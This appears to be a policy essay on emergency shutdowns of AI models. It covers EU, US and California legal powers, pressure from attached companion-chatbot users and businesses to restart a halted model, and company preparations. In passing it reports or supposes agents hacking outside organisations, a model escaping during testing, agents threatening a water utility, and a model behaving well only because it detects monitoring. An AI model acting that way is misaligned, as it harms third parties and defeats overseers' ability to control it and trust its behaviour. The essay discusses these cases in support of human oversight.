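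The European Union has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce *Article 93* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), which lets it "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the mild wording, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

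The Commission has started to use its new position. Its AI Office sent companies their first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

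Those incidents involved agents that had hacked outside organisations, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is unclear whether the law covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act would be much easier to apply to a companion chatbot on sale to Europeans.

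The procedure allows for delay. Before requesting a recall, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can accept binding promises of milder measures instead. Users have no formal role in that dialogue, but a company arguing for a milder measure could point to their distress. Christoph adds that the unit supervising the riskiest models is small. For Wren, the Commission would probably matter most in the weeks after the halt, if it objected to a restart.

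The United States has no equivalent law, but its government has already caused one sudden withdrawal. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to new export controls, for which the government had cited national security, by announcing that it would switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as a halt to foreign use. American customers therefore seem to have lost models that the government had not ordered Anthropic to withdraw from them, much as adults in China lost companions that the new rules still allowed.

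This is the closest real case to an official emergency shutdown of models in use. An important difference is that export controls restrict who may use a technology, whereas an emergency shutdown stops a system that is dangerous whoever uses it. But the case shows that officials can make a model unavailable without first passing a law about kill switches.

In addition to the two bills above, three representatives released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that nobody has yet specified what evidence would meet that standard. The Trump administration also has a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published it as of mid-October, which made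 it hard for users to campaign for changes.

California's existing law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (text on Counsel Stack). On 18 November state officials recommended also letting California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The governor-elect plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January, so anyone who wants to weaken or strengthen them still has time to try.

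### The first hours

Once the staff on duty see an alert, attached users have almost no say in whether the system is shut down. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the companies' own staff were responsible for stopping them, and ChatGPT's users played no part.

A sympathetic employee could delay a shutdown only if nobody else on duty could stop the model. Attachment is more likely to cause a delay through a compromise that sounds sensible. Someone at the company might suggest stopping the business agents and leaving Wren on, since Wren only talks and its users would be distraught. At 2:30 in the morning, the staff may not know whether the fault is in the tools the agents use or in the model itself. The compromise could be the right decision if the fault is in the tools, but if it is in the model, the company has left the dangerous system talking to millions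 of people.

A company can decide in advance that an alert of a certain severity stops everything that runs on the model, and that staff may restore individual products only after they have found the cause. Users could object to that rule when the company adopts it, but the night staff would not have to weigh users' feelings against a threat to a water supply.

### The following weeks

When Wren's users wake up and find it gone, they can try to get it back by cancelling their subscriptions. If 100,000 users who each pay $20 a month cancel, the company loses $2 million a month. That might persuade a company that had stopped the model on its own initiative to restore it, as similar pressure helped persuade OpenAI to bring back a model in August 2025.

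The threat of losing attached users' subscriptions would be unlikely to persuade a company to defy an official shutdown order. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the government fine a company up to $20 million for each day of defiance. One day's fine could equal ten months of payments from those users, at about $2 million a month. Even 700,000 subscribers, the higher estimate of GPT-4o's daily users in early 2026, would bring in only $14 million a month.

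Going to court would be slow. PolicyRisk explains that under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the government would have five days to decide. The company would then have 60 days to seek court review. Users are not part of this process. They could bring their own case, but an American judge deciding whether to order a restart before trial would consider whether they are likely to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm, how the harms to each side compare, and what is in the public interest. Users' grief might count as harm, but the harm to the water utility's customers would weigh heavily against a restart.

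A lawsuit could still help users by forcing the company to disclose its evidence. If the logs showed that staff had misread a harmless test, the case for a restart would be much stronger, but if they showed an attack, some users might accept the shutdown.

Legislators could not pass a new law quickly enough to end most shutdowns, though a few of them could demand answers from the company or agency within days. A new law is more likely to limit the next shutdown, as the Texan families' amendment limited future visiting bans. Users would also need a powerful ally with his own reasons to help, as TikTok's users had in President Trump.

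Employees have more influence after a halt than during one. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Staff who wanted Wren back would need similar numbers, or skills the company could not replace. That seems unlikely for a companion chatbot, since OpenAI's employees were defending their chief executive and had a valuable share sale at stake.

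All of these routes depend on persuading somebody, unless the developer has already published the model's weights. Users who downloaded them before the halt could keep their companion running on their own computers, or one volunteer with rented servers could run it for thousands of others. Officials could slow the spread by telling websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop hosting them, but they could not retrieve every copy.

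The *AI Kill Switch Act* might not apply to a developer that gives away its model's weights. According to Tom's Hardware, the act covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Such a developer could earn far less than that from its model.

### Would business customers have more influence?

Businesses that depend on a model for their operations would usually have much more influence in the first week than attached users. A single bank might pay the company as much as 100,000 Wren subscribers do. It also has a contract and a manager to call, and it can say exactly how much it loses each day without the system. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported concerns about business continuity in July, less than three weeks after the bill's date.

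Some businesses would also have a stronger argument than attached users. If a hospital uses the halted model to check prescriptions, keeping it off could hurt patients, and officials would have to weigh that danger against the one that caused the halt. Someone who misses Wren can describe real suffering too, but officials would probably find it harder to measure and easier to dismiss.

Businesses' advantage might not last. A bank mainly needs its work done, so after a few weeks it may have switched to a competitor's model and stopped caring about the old one. Someone who believes that Wren exists only in the old model wouldn't accept another model as a replacement. #Keep4o campaigners were still asking for GPT-4o in May 2026, three months after its final retirement. Pressure from businesses is therefore likely to be strong but brief, while pressure from attached users could be weaker but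 last for months.

The company could also restore some uses before others, which would divide attached users from businesses. If the agents had caused harm by using tools on the internet, a version of Wren that could only exchange text with its users might be safe enough to return first. If the model had been manipulating people, the company might restore a version that sorted invoices and keep the companion switched off. Attached users would gain from allying with businesses only if both needed the same version restored.

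### Why a successful halt can look unnecessary

Suppose investigators thought on Tuesday that there was a one-in-five chance the agents would cut off the water. A week later the taps are still running, and Wren's users say the company panicked. But with the model off, the taps would be running whether or not the agents had been about to attack, so the chance that the halt prevented a disaster is still one in five.

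A halt that works can increase the pressure to restart, because people can see what they lost but not the harm the halt may have prevented. Journalists can interview a widower who lost his chatbot, Wren, but they can't identify the people whose water might have been cut off without the halt.

Something similar happened in April 2010, when ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days. Airlines lost more than a billion dollars, ran test flights and argued that the ban was excessive. No airliner had crashed. Regulators reopened the airspace under new rules that let planes fly through thin ash. In 2011 Gislason and colleagues concluded that the ash had been sharp and hard enough to endanger aircraft, so the original concern was reasonable.

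The airlines were partly right, though. The old rule had treated almost any ash as too much, and their pressure helped produce a better one. Pressure to restart an AI system can also lead to better decisions when a company has been too cautious or has stopped looking for the cause. It becomes dangerous when the company gives in because it is tired of complaints, without having learned anything new.

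The company can respond to the pressure with evidence. If it has kept the weights and the records of what the agents did, investigators can run the model on an isolated computer and see whether it tries the same thing again. Outside investigators would be more convincing than the company's own. Some evidence would have to stay secret because a full account of the break-in could help other attackers. Some users will assume that the withheld evidence would have proved them right.

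A restart is also a weak test of whether the model is safe. If the company switches Wren back on and nothing happens for a week, the model may be safe, but it may also be that nothing has triggered the fault again, or that a capable system is behaving well because it detects that people are monitoring it.

### What companies could prepare

The measures that make retirements easier mostly don't work in an emergency. Giving long notice, or running the old and new models side by side for a few months, would leave the dangerous model on, and notice would also warn it.

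In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. It later went further with Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to paying users after retirement.

A company could not keep offering access to a model that had just attacked a water utility. Keeping the weights could still help investigators, who could study the model, and users, who would know that nobody had destroyed it. But it would also keep alive users' hope of a restart, and thieves could steal the weights. According to Nolan, Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was partly meant to tighten security around weights. A company that promises to keep a model should say that it is not promising to run it again, and whether any model would be too dangerous to keep.

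A safer fallback model would help businesses most, since many of them would accept a somewhat worse tool for a few weeks. It could also help some attached users, if the company had already copied their companion's personality and memories to it. The fallback must not have the fault that prompted the shutdown, but an earlier version trained in much the same way might have it too. The company would also need enough computers to run the fallback for everyone at once.

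Bureau of AI recommends that organisations document how to disable each important system, how long that takes and what stops working as a result, and then practise disabling them. A company could include companion chatbots in these drills by letting volunteers spend a day with the fallback. It would have to ask users first, because automatic switching between models was one of the things that infuriated GPT-4o's users.

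The easiest measure is to warn people early. When someone creates a companion, the app could say that the company may suspend it without notice if the model becomes dangerous. Many people would skip the warning, and it would not make the loss hurt less. But it would avoid the grievance that OpenAI created when it promised "plenty of notice" and then gave 15 days.

The same message could explain how a suspended model might return. A company could promise to publish a first explanation within a day or two, name an outside investigator, and restart the model only after that investigator has found the cause and tested the repair. Wren's users would then know what had to happen before it returned, and could reasonably complain if the company missed its deadlines. Business customers need the same terms in their contracts, which may otherwise entitle them to more notice than an emergency allows.
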